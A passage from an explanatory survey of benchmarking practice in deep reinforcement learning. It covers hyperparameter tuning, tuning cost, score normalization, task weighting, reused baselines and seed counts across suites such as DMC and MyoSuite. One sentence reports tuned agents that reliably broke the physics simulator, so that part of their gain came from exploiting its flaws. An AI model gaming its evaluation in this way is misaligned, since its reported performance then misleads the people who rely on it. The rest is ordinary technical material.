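1. To add observations, they would append random numbers with no bearing on the task until the agent received 67 or 223 values. A separate version would append copies of existing measurements, because irrelevant information and repeated information may have different effects.
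2. To add actions, they would split each of the three motors into 13 weaker ones, for a total of 39. The average of each group's commands would set the torque, so the hopper could make exactly the same movements as before.
3. To separate exploration from learning, they would train one group of agents with independent random commands and another with the same random variation for all 13 motors at a joint.

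Each version should have the same reward, starting positions, termination rule and budget of environment steps. Researchers would also need to control the entropy bonus, since SAC's default target entropy depends on the number of action dimensions. They could run SAC, CrossQ and MBPO with at least ten seeds each, and repeat the SAC runs with layer normalization in the critic.

If MBPO failed on the enlarged Gym Hopper, dimensionality alone would be enough to cause a failure like those on DMC. If it still learned well, something other than dimensionality would have to explain the DMC failures. If performance dropped only when the random commands were independent, that would suggest a problem with exploration, while a drop that layer normalization repaired would suggest a problem with the critic.

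Redundant motors do not reproduce the difficulty of controlling more joints. Researchers can study that difficulty separately with DMC's swimmer, which comes in versions with 6 and 15 links. Adding links changes how the body moves as well as the number of actions, but the swimmer cannot fall over, so balance does not complicate the comparison as it does between a hopper and a humanoid.

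## What hyperparameter tuning hides and what it cannot repair

An algorithm that fails on a new suite may only need different hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the network width. In a comparison like the enlarged-Hopper experiment, how much researchers tune each algorithm can determine which one wins. CrossQ and MBPO failed on DMC tasks even after tuning, but MBPO's search did not include the two changes that later fixed it on most of those tasks.

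### Tuning per task, per suite or once

Researchers can choose the best settings for each task separately, choose one group of settings for each suite, or use the same settings everywhere. In an invented example, algorithms A and B can each use a low or a high learning rate, and they earn these returns on two tasks:

| Algorithm and learning rate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 900 | 300 | 600 |
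| A, high | 200 | 900 | 550 |
| B, low | 750 | 720 | 735 |
| B, high | 800 | 600 | 700 |

With per-task tuning, A wins, scoring 900 on both tasks against B's average of 760. If each algorithm has to use one learning rate for both tasks, B wins, with a best average of 735 against A's 600. With tuning per suite, A wins if the two tasks belong to different suites, and B wins if they belong to the same one.

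Both rankings can be useful. A is the better choice for an engineer who has one robot and a good simulator to tune on, while B is better for someone who needs an algorithm to work on an unfamiliar task at the first attempt. Readers can be misled when a paper tunes per task and they assume that the winner will also do well without tuning.

Tuning has also reversed real rankings. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. On 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ (Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning) beat IQL (Implicit Q-Learning) when both used published settings, but tuning on each dataset put IQL ahead.

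In the same study, scores varied more between configurations (complete sets of hyperparameters) than between random seeds in 92% of the algorithm-and-dataset pairs, or 83% with outliers removed. Running more seeds gives a more precise score for a badly tuned baseline, but comparing other algorithms against that baseline is still unfair.

### The steps that tuning uses

Suppose a paper reports that an algorithm learns a task in one million environment steps, but its developers first tried 20 configurations for a million steps each. Anyone who has to repeat that search needs 20 million steps, or 60 million with three seeds per configuration. On DMC Hopper, one million steps are about 5.6 hours of simulated time, and 20 million are about 111 hours. An algorithm that needs five million steps but works with its default settings looks five times less sample-efficient on the learning curve, yet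 it takes only a quarter as many steps as the 20-million-step search.

Reusing the tuned settings spreads the 20 million search steps over more tasks. If the same settings work on 50 later tasks, the search adds only 400,000 steps to each, whereas if they work on only one task, all 20 million count toward that task.

Tuning also biases the reported score. Suppose all 20 configurations have a true average return of 500, and chance errors in the measured averages have a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the 20 measured averages will typically be about 593, although no configuration is better than any other. Rerunning the winner with new seeds removes this bias.

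*Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning is Easy, Actually*, by Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, reports an extreme case from Bigfish, a video game in the ProcGen suite, where one tuned configuration scored about eight times as high on the seeds used for tuning as on new ones. Papers usually don't report their tuning seeds, so a later researcher can't tell whether a published baseline has this advantage. The accompanying paper, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023), recommends using separate seeds for tuning and testing.

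### One setting for a set of tasks

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a procedure for comparing algorithms that must use one configuration on every task:

1. Run every configuration on every task a few times, for example with three seeds.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale from 0 to 1, so that tasks with large returns don't dominate.
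3. For each algorithm, select the configuration with the highest average across all tasks.
4. Run only that configuration again with many more seeds, such as 100 per task, and report those results.

For the conversion in step 2, the researchers pool all the scores on a task, from every algorithm and configuration. They then replace each score with the share of the pool that is lower. A return higher than three quarters of the pool becomes 0.75, whether returns on that task are in the tens or the thousands. The converted score therefore depends on which algorithms and configurations are in the pool.

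Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, to find out how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions. They made 250 runs for every combination of algorithm, configuration and task, and treated the results as the true performance. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from these runs.

With per-task tuning and three runs per configuration, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly on Acrobot, and 54% did so on Cliff World, a simple navigation task. With 30 runs, the error rates were still 22% and 14%. They fell to 1% or less on all six tasks only with 100 runs.

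The cross-environment procedure produced the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulated papers, using three runs per configuration for tuning and 250 runs per task for the final evaluation. The whole experiment took about 1,760 hours of processor time, compared with about 2,210 for per-task tuning with ten runs. However, the two procedures' error rates are not directly comparable, because an overall ranking averages over six tasks and is easier to get right than a ranking on one task. The cross-environment procedure's conclusions about individual tasks were also less consistent.

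The procedure exposed failures that per-task tuning had hidden. DeepQ, a version of DQN with a squared-error loss, looked reliable when the researchers tuned it for each task, but with its best shared configuration it did worse than a random policy on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Patterson and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of tuning on a few tasks and then using those settings on the whole suite. The original advice for Atari, for instance, was to tune on five of the 57 games. In the simulated papers, tuning on two of the six small tasks gave very different rankings depending on which two were used, even with 100 runs per configuration. A researcher who tunes an algorithm on Gym and then runs it on DMC takes a similar risk.

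In the largest demonstration, Patterson and colleagues used 28 DMC tasks to settle a disagreement about exploration in DDPG, the algorithm on which ALM builds. Some researchers add independent random noise to each action, while others use Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which changes gradually, so successive actions get similar noise. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 configurations with three runs per task, then ran the selected one 30 times per task. They found no meaningful difference overall. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better on ten tasks, but by a large margin only on walker-run, so an experiment on walker-run alone would have been misleading.

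This method shows whether one configuration works across a known set of tasks, but not whether it will work on a new task, because the researchers select and test it on the same set. Kleuker and colleagues measured both in about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks. They first calculated how much of its peak score an algorithm loses when it uses the same configuration for every task. In the invented table above, A loses 300 of its 900 points, or 33%, and B loses 25 of 760, or about 3%. On the study's seven tasks with continuous actions, PPO lost 38% and SAC lost 17.5%.

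For the second measurement, Kleuker and colleagues selected the configuration that performed best across all tasks but one and tested it on the remaining task. On the continuous-action tasks, PPO kept less than half of its peak score, while the best variant of SAC, whose critic targets include several consecutive stored rewards, kept about 75%. These figures depend on the range of settings searched, which they centered on a configuration tuned for SAC. PPO might have kept more of its score in a range centered on its own best settings.

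### A lower bound on the cost of tuning

The number of configurations grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. With three values for each, four hyperparameters give 81 configurations and ten give 59,049. Tang and Zhang argue in *Position* that this growth is a much bigger problem in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

In supervised learning, every configuration can use the same training and test data, so the amount of data needed grows only with the natural logarithm of the number of configurations (about 4.4 for 81 configurations and 11 for 59,049). In reinforcement learning, each configuration normally collects its own data, so splitting a fixed budget equally among 81 configurations leaves each with 1/81 of it.

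Tang and Zhang prove that no cleverer method can guarantee much better results without further assumptions. For a total budget of *T* episodes and a set Θ of configurations, no "black-box" tuning method can guarantee, with probability above one half, a final policy π̂ that satisfies

$$\max_\pi V^\pi-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\frac{2T}{|\Theta|},\ \frac12\right)$$

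*V* is a policy's expected return, so the left side is how far π̂ falls short of the best possible policy. On the right, ε_θ(*n*, ½) is the shortfall that configuration θ is guaranteed not to exceed, with probability one half, after *n* episodes. With 81 configurations and 8,100 episodes, no method can guarantee a result as good as the best configuration would guarantee after 200 episodes.

At most 40 of the 81 configurations can receive more than 200 episodes each, because 41 would need more than 8,200 episodes in total. If nothing identifies the best configuration in advance, it is more likely than not to be among the 41 or more that receive 200 or fewer.

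The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The tuning method can run each configuration and see how well it does, but it cannot use the algorithm's internal workings. This rules out sharing data between configurations. With an off-policy algorithm such as SAC, one configuration could in principle learn from transitions that another collected.
- A configuration that starts badly may later become the best, so it is never safe to stop one early.
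- The bound describes the worst case. On a typical task, good configurations may be common and easy to recognize.

Tang and Zhang use the bound to define "effective" sample complexity as the number of episodes the best configuration needs multiplied by the number of configurations. They applied this measure to three on-policy algorithms on five Gym tasks. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has no critic, had 9 configurations, and plain PPO had 27. PPO with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which blends short-term and long-term estimates of how good an action was, had 81.

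PPO with GAE won when only the best configurations were compared, but plain PPO won once tuning was counted. GAE triples the number of configurations, so it would have to make PPO learn more than three times as fast to justify its extra hyperparameter. GRPO had the fewest settings but did worst, and it never reached the target return on two of the tasks.

The measure depends heavily on the experimenter's choice of grid. If users set GAE's extra hyperparameter to one sensible value, PPO with GAE also has 27 configurations and the penalty disappears. Tang and Zhang found that tuning one or two of the four hyperparameters often beat tuning all four. But they set the others using results from the same five tasks, and their measure doesn't count the tuning needed to find those values.

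### Why tuning can still be cheap

Eimer and colleagues are more optimistic in their post on automated machine learning (AutoML), which uses algorithms to choose settings. They tuned IDAAC, an algorithm for ProcGen games, with DEHB, an optimizer that gives many configurations short trial runs, continues the promising ones, and combines their settings to propose new configurations. With a budget equal to 64 full training runs, about 8% of the 810 runs in the original developers' grid search, DEHB outperformed that search on average.

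The search covered 14 hyperparameters. A full grid with three values for each would have about 4.8 million configurations, far more than 64 runs could cover. Eimer and colleagues explain why so few runs can be enough. In their tests of PPO, DQN and SAC, most hyperparameters affected performance, but they did not interact in complicated ways, and good values did not lie in narrow ranges. An optimizer can therefore use the results from one configuration to choose the next.

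The two results are compatible. Tang and Zhang's theorem is about what a tuning method can guarantee on every possible problem, including one where the best configuration performs very poorly for most of training. DEHB has no such guarantee. It stops weak configurations early, which usually works on real tasks because early results help predict final performance. It also only had to outperform a grid search, and may not have found the best configuration.

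The AutoML results cast doubt on effective sample complexity as a measure of how much data tuning needs in practice, because a good optimizer doesn't have to try every hyperparameter setting in the grid. But 64 runs still use 64 times as many steps as one run, so reporting only the final run leaves out most of the data used.

A hyperparameter search with few trials can find a good configuration for each algorithm without showing reliably which algorithm is better. In Omi and colleagues' tests with continuous actions, scores improved little after 25 to 50 trials per algorithm and dataset, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing with further tuning. When two algorithms have similar scores, a small improvement in one can reverse their order.

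Past searches can also provide better defaults. Omi and colleagues set each hyperparameter to its median value among the best tenth of trials from a group of environments. On 25 held-out environments, these defaults achieved an interquartile mean of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a software library's standard settings and 0.93 for full tuning. The new defaults therefore gave half the benefit of full tuning with no search on the new task. Since these results come from offline learning, they may not carry over to algorithms such as SAC that collect their own data.

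### CrossQ's tuning advantage

In their DMC experiments, Palenicek and colleagues ran a grid search over CrossQ's learning rates and network sizes but left SAC at its standard settings, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and 256 units per layer.

This unequal tuning favored CrossQ, which makes its poor results more convincing. On humanoid-walk, CrossQ was tuned and had wider layers and five times as many updates per step, yet it only matched SAC. The unequal tuning would also weaken any claim that CrossQ beats SAC on DMC, because some of the lead could come from tuning.

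CrossQ's results still varied widely between seeds after tuning. A grid search that picks the configuration with the best average cannot remove an instability that all the configurations share.

The growth of CrossQ's weights, which lowers its effective learning rate during training, may be an instability of this kind. A fixed learning rate that suits the start of training is then too low near the end. A search over fixed learning rates can find the best compromise between early and late training, while weight normalization removes much of the problem.

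The experiments also included some tuning per suite. CrossQ and SAC used a discount factor γ of 0.99 on DMC and 0.95 on MyoSuite. A reward 20 decisions away counts for 82% of its value at 0.99 and 36% at 0.95. BRO used 0.99 on both suites, so any difference between its results and CrossQ's on MyoSuite may come from the discount factor as well as the algorithm.

### The 441-run search for a better MBPO

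Barkley and Fridovich-Keil searched much more widely for settings that would make MBPO work on DMC. They varied the learned model's hyperparameters in two sweeps:

| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | hopper-stand | hopper-stand and humanoid-stand |
| Configurations | 93 | 81 |
| Seeds per configuration and task | 3 | 1 |
| Environment steps per run | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Units per layer | 50 to 400 | 200 to 800 |
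| Learning rate | 0.00015 to 0.0006 | 0.00015 to 0.0006 |
| Steps between rounds of model training | 125 to 500 | 125 to 500 |
| Model training steps | 1,250 to 10,000 | Not varied |
| Generated transitions per environment step | 100 to 1,600 | 200 to 800 |
| Networks that generate predictions | 1, 3 or 5 | Not varied |
| Total runs | 279 | 162 |

The sweeps together covered 174 configurations and about 46 million environment steps. No configuration performed consistently well. In the first sweep, one run briefly reached a return of 93 on hopper-stand, then fell back to nearly random performance. SAC averages about 300 on that task after the same 50,000 steps.

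Some settings made the model more accurate without improving the policy. This fits the later finding that the model was failing to capture the reward, which made up only a small part of the measured error.

Rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly later repaired MBPO on five of seven DMC tasks, but the sweeps included neither fix. All 174 configurations used unscaled targets and predicted the change in state, so the search compared versions of the same faulty design. A wider network or a lower learning rate can change how well the model fits its targets without changing the targets themselves.

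Adding the two changes to the search one at a time would probably not have revealed the repair either. Neither was enough alone, so a researcher could reasonably have dropped both.

Fixing the targets also changed the effect of another hyperparameter. Widening the model's layers to 400 units did not help in the sweeps, but it improved some scores in the follow-up study once the targets were correct. A sweep's finding that a hyperparameter has no effect therefore applies only to the version of the algorithm tested.

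The choice of tasks also made the repair harder to find. Of the 441 runs, 360 were on hopper-stand, where even the repaired algorithm falls short of SAC, and only 81 were on humanoid-stand, where the repair works.

The sweeps are good evidence that tuning these hyperparameters would not fix MBPO's failure on the two tasks, but weak evidence that nothing else would, because a search can only find solutions among the options it includes. When every configuration in a broad search fails, the result still suggests that researchers should examine what the configurations have in common.

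### What has changed since 2018

In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* that hyperparameters, random seeds and details of the code could each change the outcome of a comparison. Tang and Zhang cite that paper for reports of researchers tuning even the random seed, which credits the algorithm with results that come from luck.

AIhub's *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model based reinforcement learning* (2021) summarizes a study that applied automated tuning to model-based algorithms, and notes that few others had tried AutoML methods in reinforcement learning. The researchers also adjusted settings during training. When one agent did well, others copied its network weights and replay buffer. Tang and Zhang's bound excludes this kind of data sharing. The tuned agents earned much higher returns, but they also reliably broke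 the physics simulator, so some of the gain probably came from exploiting its flaws.

Since then, some researchers have begun to report the effect of tuning. Kleuker and colleagues evaluate SAC and PPO over a range of settings. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how its method's expected success rate rises with the tuning budget. On a task where a simulated ant must get through a maze, the method succeeds 65% of the time with one arbitrarily chosen configuration, while three competing methods reach 53%, 42% and 39% after tuning for that task. Reporting results across tuning budgets is more informative than comparing only the best scores, because it shows that the method's lead does not depend on a long search.

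More algorithms also come with one configuration for several suites. DR.Q, the algorithm introduced in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026), uses a single set of hyperparameters on 73 tasks. Other recent algorithms come close to this, but most still adjust something:

| Algorithm | Test tasks | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| DR.Q | 73 from Gym, DMC and HumanoidBench | Action repeat |
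| XQC | 55 from Gym, DMC, MyoSuite and HumanoidBench | Action repeat and discount factor, by fixed rules |
| FlashSAC, one simulator | 40 from Gym, DMC, MyoSuite and HumanoidBench | Small adjustments for each suite |
| DreamerV3 | More than 150, from robot control to Minecraft | No hyperparameters |
| CrossQ with weight normalization | 25 from DMC and MyoSuite | Discount factor for each suite |
| WIMLE | DMC, MyoSuite and HumanoidBench | Number of model steps for each task |

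Some papers treat action repeat as part of the task and others treat it as a hyperparameter, so "one hyperparameter setting" can mean different things in different papers.

A shared configuration is good evidence that an algorithm does not need separate tuning for each task tested. It does not show how many configurations the developers tried before choosing it, or whether they chose it using the same tasks. A test on a suite that the developers did not use for tuning would be more convincing. For example, DR.Q's 73 tasks include none from MyoSuite, so its single configuration could be tested there.

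## How the choice of tasks and averages shapes claims of progress

Even with the hyperparameters fixed, researchers make many choices before they claim a state-of-the-art result. They choose the suite, the tasks within it, the number of environment steps, the scale for comparing scores and the way to average them. They also decide whether to rerun competing algorithms or copy published scores. Each of these choices can be sensible and still change which algorithm ranks first.

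### Which suite and which tasks

As in the Hopper case study, the choice of suite can reverse a ranking even when one team runs both algorithms. Nauman and colleagues ran CrossQ and SAC with ten seeds each on the 40 tasks they used to evaluate BRO. After a million steps, the IQM scores were as follows (1 is the best possible):

| Suite | CrossQ | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| DMC, 15 tasks | 0.106 | 0.391 |
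| MetaWorld, 15 tasks | 0.000 | 0.303 |
| MyoSuite, 10 tasks | 0.474 | 0.276 |

A paper that tested only on MyoSuite could have presented CrossQ as a large improvement on SAC, while one that tested only on DMC would have found it much worse. The comparison slightly favored SAC, which was tuned and made two updates per step, while CrossQ used settings from Gym. This may explain part of SAC's lead on DMC and MetaWorld, but not CrossQ's lead on MyoSuite.

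Nauman and colleagues chose the 40 tasks with the "biggest optimality gap", where earlier algorithms fell furthest short of the maximum. This choice was reasonable because modern algorithms solve many of the easier tasks within 100,000 steps, so those tasks no longer distinguish between the methods. But an average over the hardest tasks does not estimate performance on the whole suite.

This selection can also favor the new algorithm. Nauman and colleagues took the gaps from the evaluations in the TD-MPC2 paper and also took TD-MPC2's scores from its authors. Suppose TD-MPC2's true score is 0.70 on two tasks, but by chance its published runs average 0.60 on one and 0.80 on the other. If a researcher picks the task with the larger gap and reuses the published score of 0.60, an equally good algorithm will appear to lead by 0.10. Rerunning TD-MPC2 on the chosen task would remove the bias. Chance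 is unlikely to explain BRO's lead on the Dog and Humanoid tasks, where it scored 0.864 and TD-MPC2 scored 0.527, but it could matter where the lead is small.

The BRO team ran its main design experiments on ten of the same 40 tasks, five from DMC and five from MetaWorld. The other 30 are a better test of whether the design carries over to other tasks. They include all ten MyoSuite tasks, on which BRO scored 0.980.

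Even an average labeled "DMC" can give the same tasks very different weights. The seven Dog and Humanoid tasks make up 47% of the DMC tasks in BRO's evaluation and 44% in WIMLE's. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) tests EfficientTDMPC, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, on 28 DMC tasks, of which 21 are easy and seven are hard by the standard split. The paper averages each group separately and weights the two averages equally, so one hard task counts as much as three easy ones.

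### Where the learning curves stop

The step budget can decide a close comparison. Averaged over BRO's 40 tasks, TD-MPC2 was ahead of BRO (Fast) early in training and behind it later:

| Environment steps | BRO (Fast) | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.113 | 0.204 |
| 200,000 | 0.384 | 0.519 |
| 500,000 | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.878 | 0.842 |

On MetaWorld, even the standard version of BRO was well behind TD-MPC2 at 200,000 steps (0.642 to 0.835) before it took the lead.

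A long budget can also hide differences. Aghabozorgi and colleagues give these IQM scores for MyoSuite:

| Environment steps | SimbaV2 | SimBa | BRO | WIMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.724 | 0.566 | 0.440 | 0.460 |
| 200,000 | 0.830 | 0.728 | 0.736 | 0.620 |
| 500,000 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.816 | 0.928 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 0.952 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The gap between the best and worst of these four algorithms shrinks from 0.284 at 100,000 steps to 0.038 at a million. At that point, no new algorithm could beat SimbaV2 by more than 0.010, because the maximum score is 1. The IQM also makes the maximum easier to reach because it ignores the lowest quarter of the runs, so an algorithm could fail completely on two of the ten tasks and still get a perfect score.

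Evers and colleagues limited their headline chart to the first half of each suite's budget to highlight early performance. Measured by the area under the learning curve, EfficientTDMPC beat the earlier algorithms by more than 45%. This number is useful to someone who can run only half the steps, but it does not show which algorithm is best at the end of training. The researchers explain the restriction in an appendix and also publish the full curves.

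Researchers must also decide which point on a run's curve counts as its score. In *Beyond Isolation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of add-ons to SAC on 18 tasks that "remain challenging". They calculated IQM scores from the highest return or success rate each run achieved during training. This is reasonable for a user who can save the best policy and recognize it later. But an agent that learns a skill and then loses it keeps its highest score, so this is a poor measure of stability. For example, the MBPO tuning run that briefly reached 93 on hopper-stand would still score 93.

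### Putting scores on one scale

HumanoidBench returns do not share a common maximum, so researchers usually convert a return *x* into a score with this formula:

$$\text{score}=\frac{x-x_{\text{random}}}{x_{\text{target}}-x_{\text{random}}}$$

A random policy scores 0, and one that reaches the designers' target scores 1. The target is 700 for both crawling and running, but a random policy earns about 273 on crawling and 2 on running. A return of 486 therefore scores 0.50 on crawling and 0.69 on running. If the designers had set the running target at 500, the same return would score 0.97 on running. The choice of targets affects how much each task contributes to the average.

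Another method is to divide each return by a baseline algorithm's return on the same task. Suppose algorithm A earns 100 and 900 on two tasks, and B earns 200 and 450. With A as the baseline, B's scores are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% better. With B as the baseline, A's scores are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% better. The raw averages are 500 for A and 325 for B.

Evers and colleagues divided returns by those of BMPC, the algorithm they had extended. This makes the improvement over BMPC easy to read, but it gives extra weight to tasks where BMPC did badly. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, warn that any single baseline can unintentionally favor one algorithm, so they use a weighted combination of all the algorithms instead.

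### Three possible winners from one set of scores

Weights matter most when each algorithm is good at something different. At 200,000 steps, Aghabozorgi and colleagues' tables put WIMLE first on the Dog and Humanoid tasks and SimbaV2 first on MyoSuite. The last two columns below are weighted averages of those scores:

| Algorithm | Dog and Humanoid | MyoSuite | Equal weights | Double weight on Dog and Humanoid |
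|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMLE | 0.389 | 0.620 | 0.505 | 0.466 |
| BRO | 0.290 | 0.736 | 0.513 | 0.439 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.200 | 0.830 | 0.515 | 0.410 |

With equal weights, SimbaV2 is just ahead and WIMLE is last. Doubling the weight on the Dog and Humanoid tasks reverses the order. SimbaV2 leads when those tasks carry less than about 51% of the total weight, BRO leads between about 51% and 54%, and WIMLE leads above that.

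This calculation is only illustrative. The IQM of a combined set of runs is not the average of two separate IQMs, because pooling changes which runs count as the lowest and highest quarters. The averages also mix returns with success rates, and a lead of 0.002 is far too small to separate SimbaV2 from BRO. But the individual suite scores do not depend on this calculation, and they show that which algorithm is best overall depends on how much a reader cares about walking compared with handling objects.

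Aghabozorgi and colleagues credit WIMLE with superior sample efficiency across 40 tasks from DMC, MyoSuite and HumanoidBench. The claim fits the average, but SimbaV2 was ahead of WIMLE on MyoSuite at all four measured points in training. The researchers note that WIMLE only matches strong competitors on MyoSuite by the end of training.

### Copied baselines

Copying a competitor's published scores saves computing time and avoids the common problem of researchers tuning their own algorithm more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The original developers probably ran theirs well. But copied scores reflect the original task versions, settings and chance errors.

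Reused baseline scores can make one result look like several. The BRO and WIMLE papers both show TD-MPC2 losing to a newer algorithm, but their TD-MPC2 scores match to three decimal places at all four points in training, on both MyoSuite and the Dog and Humanoid tasks. The papers almost certainly use the same TD-MPC2 runs, so the second does not independently confirm those scores. The first CrossQ follow-up likewise compared its new version with scores from BRO's developers.

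Papers can report very different scores for the same baseline when they use different runs. After a million steps on the same ten MyoSuite tasks, SAC has an interquartile mean of 0.276 in Nauman and colleagues' results and 0.714 in Aghabozorgi and colleagues'. A new algorithm that scored 0.900 would have more than three times the first SAC score but only about a quarter more than the second. Different implementations or settings probably explain the gap, but neither paper includes a direct test.

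BRO's reported scores also vary. On the Dog and Humanoid tasks at 500,000 steps, its developers report 0.661 and Aghabozorgi and colleagues report 0.355, although both report 0.864 at a million steps. BRO resets all its parameters every 250,000 steps, so an evaluation just after a reset could measure the agent's performance before it recovers. In the WIMLE paper, BRO's score on HumanoidBench also drops from 0.127 at 200,000 steps to 0.100 at 500,000, then rises to 0.530, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The choice of source affects how large WIMLE's advantage appears, because its score of 0.803 at 500,000 steps is more than twice the lower BRO score but only about 20% above the higher one.

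Evers and colleagues tested EfficientTDMPC on HumanoidBench's version of the robot with hands, but compared it with SimbaV2 scores from the easier version without hands. They treated those scores as an upper bound on what SimbaV2 would achieve with hands, so the mismatch probably made EfficientTDMPC's lead look smaller. Their results for DR.Q also lacked four of the 14 HumanoidBench tasks. They disclose both problems, which readers could not have learned from the names of the algorithms and the suite.

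### Strong averages and simple baselines

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, a single algorithm meant to do well on many kinds of tasks. MR.Q learns features by predicting what will happen next, but it doesn't plan ahead or train on generated data. With one set of hyperparameters, it was competitive with both specialized and general algorithms on several benchmarks. It also trained much faster than general model-based methods.

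Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe MR.Q as the strongest method overall on continuous control, but note that it does worse than TD7, an older algorithm, on Gym. Someone with a Gym-like locomotion task might therefore do better with TD7, despite its lower overall average.

Whether a method is "strongest overall" also depends on which methods it is compared with and how many steps they are trained for. In Aghabozorgi and colleagues' results on 16 DMC tasks, MR.Q scores 0.830 after a million steps, slightly below SimbaV2 (0.845) and BRO (0.846). The gap is much larger at 200,000 steps, where MR.Q scores 0.362, SimbaV2 0.495 and BRO 0.519.

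All of these comparisons rank one complex algorithm against another. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, instead asked how well a robot could do on Gym by repeating a fixed rhythm. "Open-loop" means that the policy ignores the robot's state. The desired angle of joint *i* at time *t* is

$$q_i(t)=a_i\sin\big(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i\big)+b_i$$

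Here *a* is the size of the swing, *b* is its center, and φ shifts the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward and push back at different speeds. A search algorithm adjusts these few numbers to increase the return, and a standard controller turns the desired angles into torques.

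The researchers trained each method for a million steps with ten seeds and obtained these average returns:

| Gym task | SAC | DDPG | Open-loop rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 265 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 11,267 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,240 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 25 | 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 563 | 1,508 |

The rhythm beat SAC on Swimmer and matched or beat DDPG on every task except HalfCheetah. Overall, it did about as well as PPO. Training on HalfCheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor, while SAC took 80 minutes, or 30 with a GPU. SAC had about 27,000 times as many parameters on average.

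Raffin and colleagues then trained both methods in a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. SAC was faster in the simulation, at 0.81 meters per second to the rhythm's 0.55. On the real robot, the rhythm reached 0.36 and SAC only 0.04, because SAC had learned jerky, high-frequency commands that did not transfer. SAC might have done better with the usual techniques for preparing a policy for real hardware, which the researchers deliberately left out, but the test still shows that a lead in simulation can disappear on the real robot.

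Some of the Gym scores are less impressive than they look. A return of 1,241 on Hopper, for example, is only a little above the roughly 1,000 earned by standing still. The method also relies on the researchers' knowledge that walking is rhythmic. It cannot recover from a fall, so it would be a poor choice for DMC Hopper, which usually starts far from upright. But its scores are a useful minimum for Gym, because an algorithm that does no better has not shown that it can use its observations to control the robot.

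### The cost of a reliable ranking

Jordan and colleagues argue that rigorous benchmarking usually takes too much computation for researchers to rely on it as the only evidence for an algorithm. They surveyed reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference. Of the papers with experiments, 91% evaluated performance, while about 35% included experiments designed to understand how an algorithm works.

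To find out how many seeds are needed for a reliable comparison, the researchers ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks. They treated the results as the true performance. They then simulated 1,000 evaluations at each of several sample sizes and checked how often the 95% bootstrap intervals did not contain the true performance.

With equal task weights, the intervals became reliable only at around 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Even then, they averaged about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, so two algorithms whose scores differed by 0.05 would often be indistinguishable.

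Jordan and colleagues also tested a way to choose the weights without favoring any algorithm. They treated the choice as a game in which one player picks algorithms and the other picks the weights that make them look worst. This keeps an algorithm from ranking first solely because of favorable weights, but it widened the intervals to about 0.18 at 100 seeds, so a fairer average can require more data.

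Influential papers often use one to five seeds, so Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing. For example, WIMLE took 15.8 hours to train for a million steps on humanoid-run. If every run took that long, training one algorithm with 100 seeds on each of 40 tasks would take about 63,000 hours, or more than seven years, on one GPU.

This argument is strongest when algorithms perform similarly. Jordan and colleagues found that distinguishing similar algorithms takes many more seeds than distinguishing well-separated ones, and that using more tasks reduced the uncertainty in the overall score. Six seeds were enough to reveal MBPO's failures on DMC, because it did no better than a random policy on several tasks, but they would not be enough to tell whether SimbaV2's 0.990 on MyoSuite is really better than BRO's 0.980.

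Jordan and colleagues recommend adding "scientific testing", controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Researchers can often find a useful question to test with whatever computing they have. For example, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested MBPO's reward predictions and found a cause that hundreds of tuning runs had not revealed.

A controlled experiment can still mislead if its setting is too narrow. Zhao and colleagues tested a change that passes the original observations to the policy and critic alongside learned features. The change slightly lowered the IQM on six tasks, from 0.175 to 0.160, when added to plain SAC. It raised the IQM from 0.514 to 0.657 in a system with a more stable network and a different replay method. The intervals overlap in both cases, so neither effect is certain, but the results suggest that how much a component helps can depend on the rest of the algorithm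 as well as on the task.

### From broad benchmarks to a map of failures

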